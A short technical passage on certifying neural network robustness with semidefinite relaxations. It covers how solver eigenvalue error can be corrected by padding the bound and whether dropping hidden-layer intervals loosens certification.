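When a certificate fails, the bound alone may not show whether the solver was inaccurate or the relaxation was loose. The dual requires the matrix Σ λᵢAᵢ − A to be positive semidefinite, but the solver's multipliers may leave it with a smallest eigenvalue of −γ. If every feasible x has ‖x‖² ≤ R², adding γR² to the bound makes it valid again. With R² = 10,000 and γ = 10⁻⁶, this adds 0.01, which is harmless for most images. With γ = 10⁻³ it adds 10, which can prevent certification even if the relaxation is exact. A verifier should therefore report the solver's error separately from the bound.

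Ueda and colleagues recommend dropping the hidden intervals because this barely changed the bounds in their tests. However, they could compare bounds only on problems that all the methods solved. This excludes the deepest networks, where keeping the intervals can make the problem unsolvable. For the ordinary network at radius 0.7, Chiu and Zhang certified about half as many images without the intervals as with them, so dropping them can make the bound too loose to be useful.
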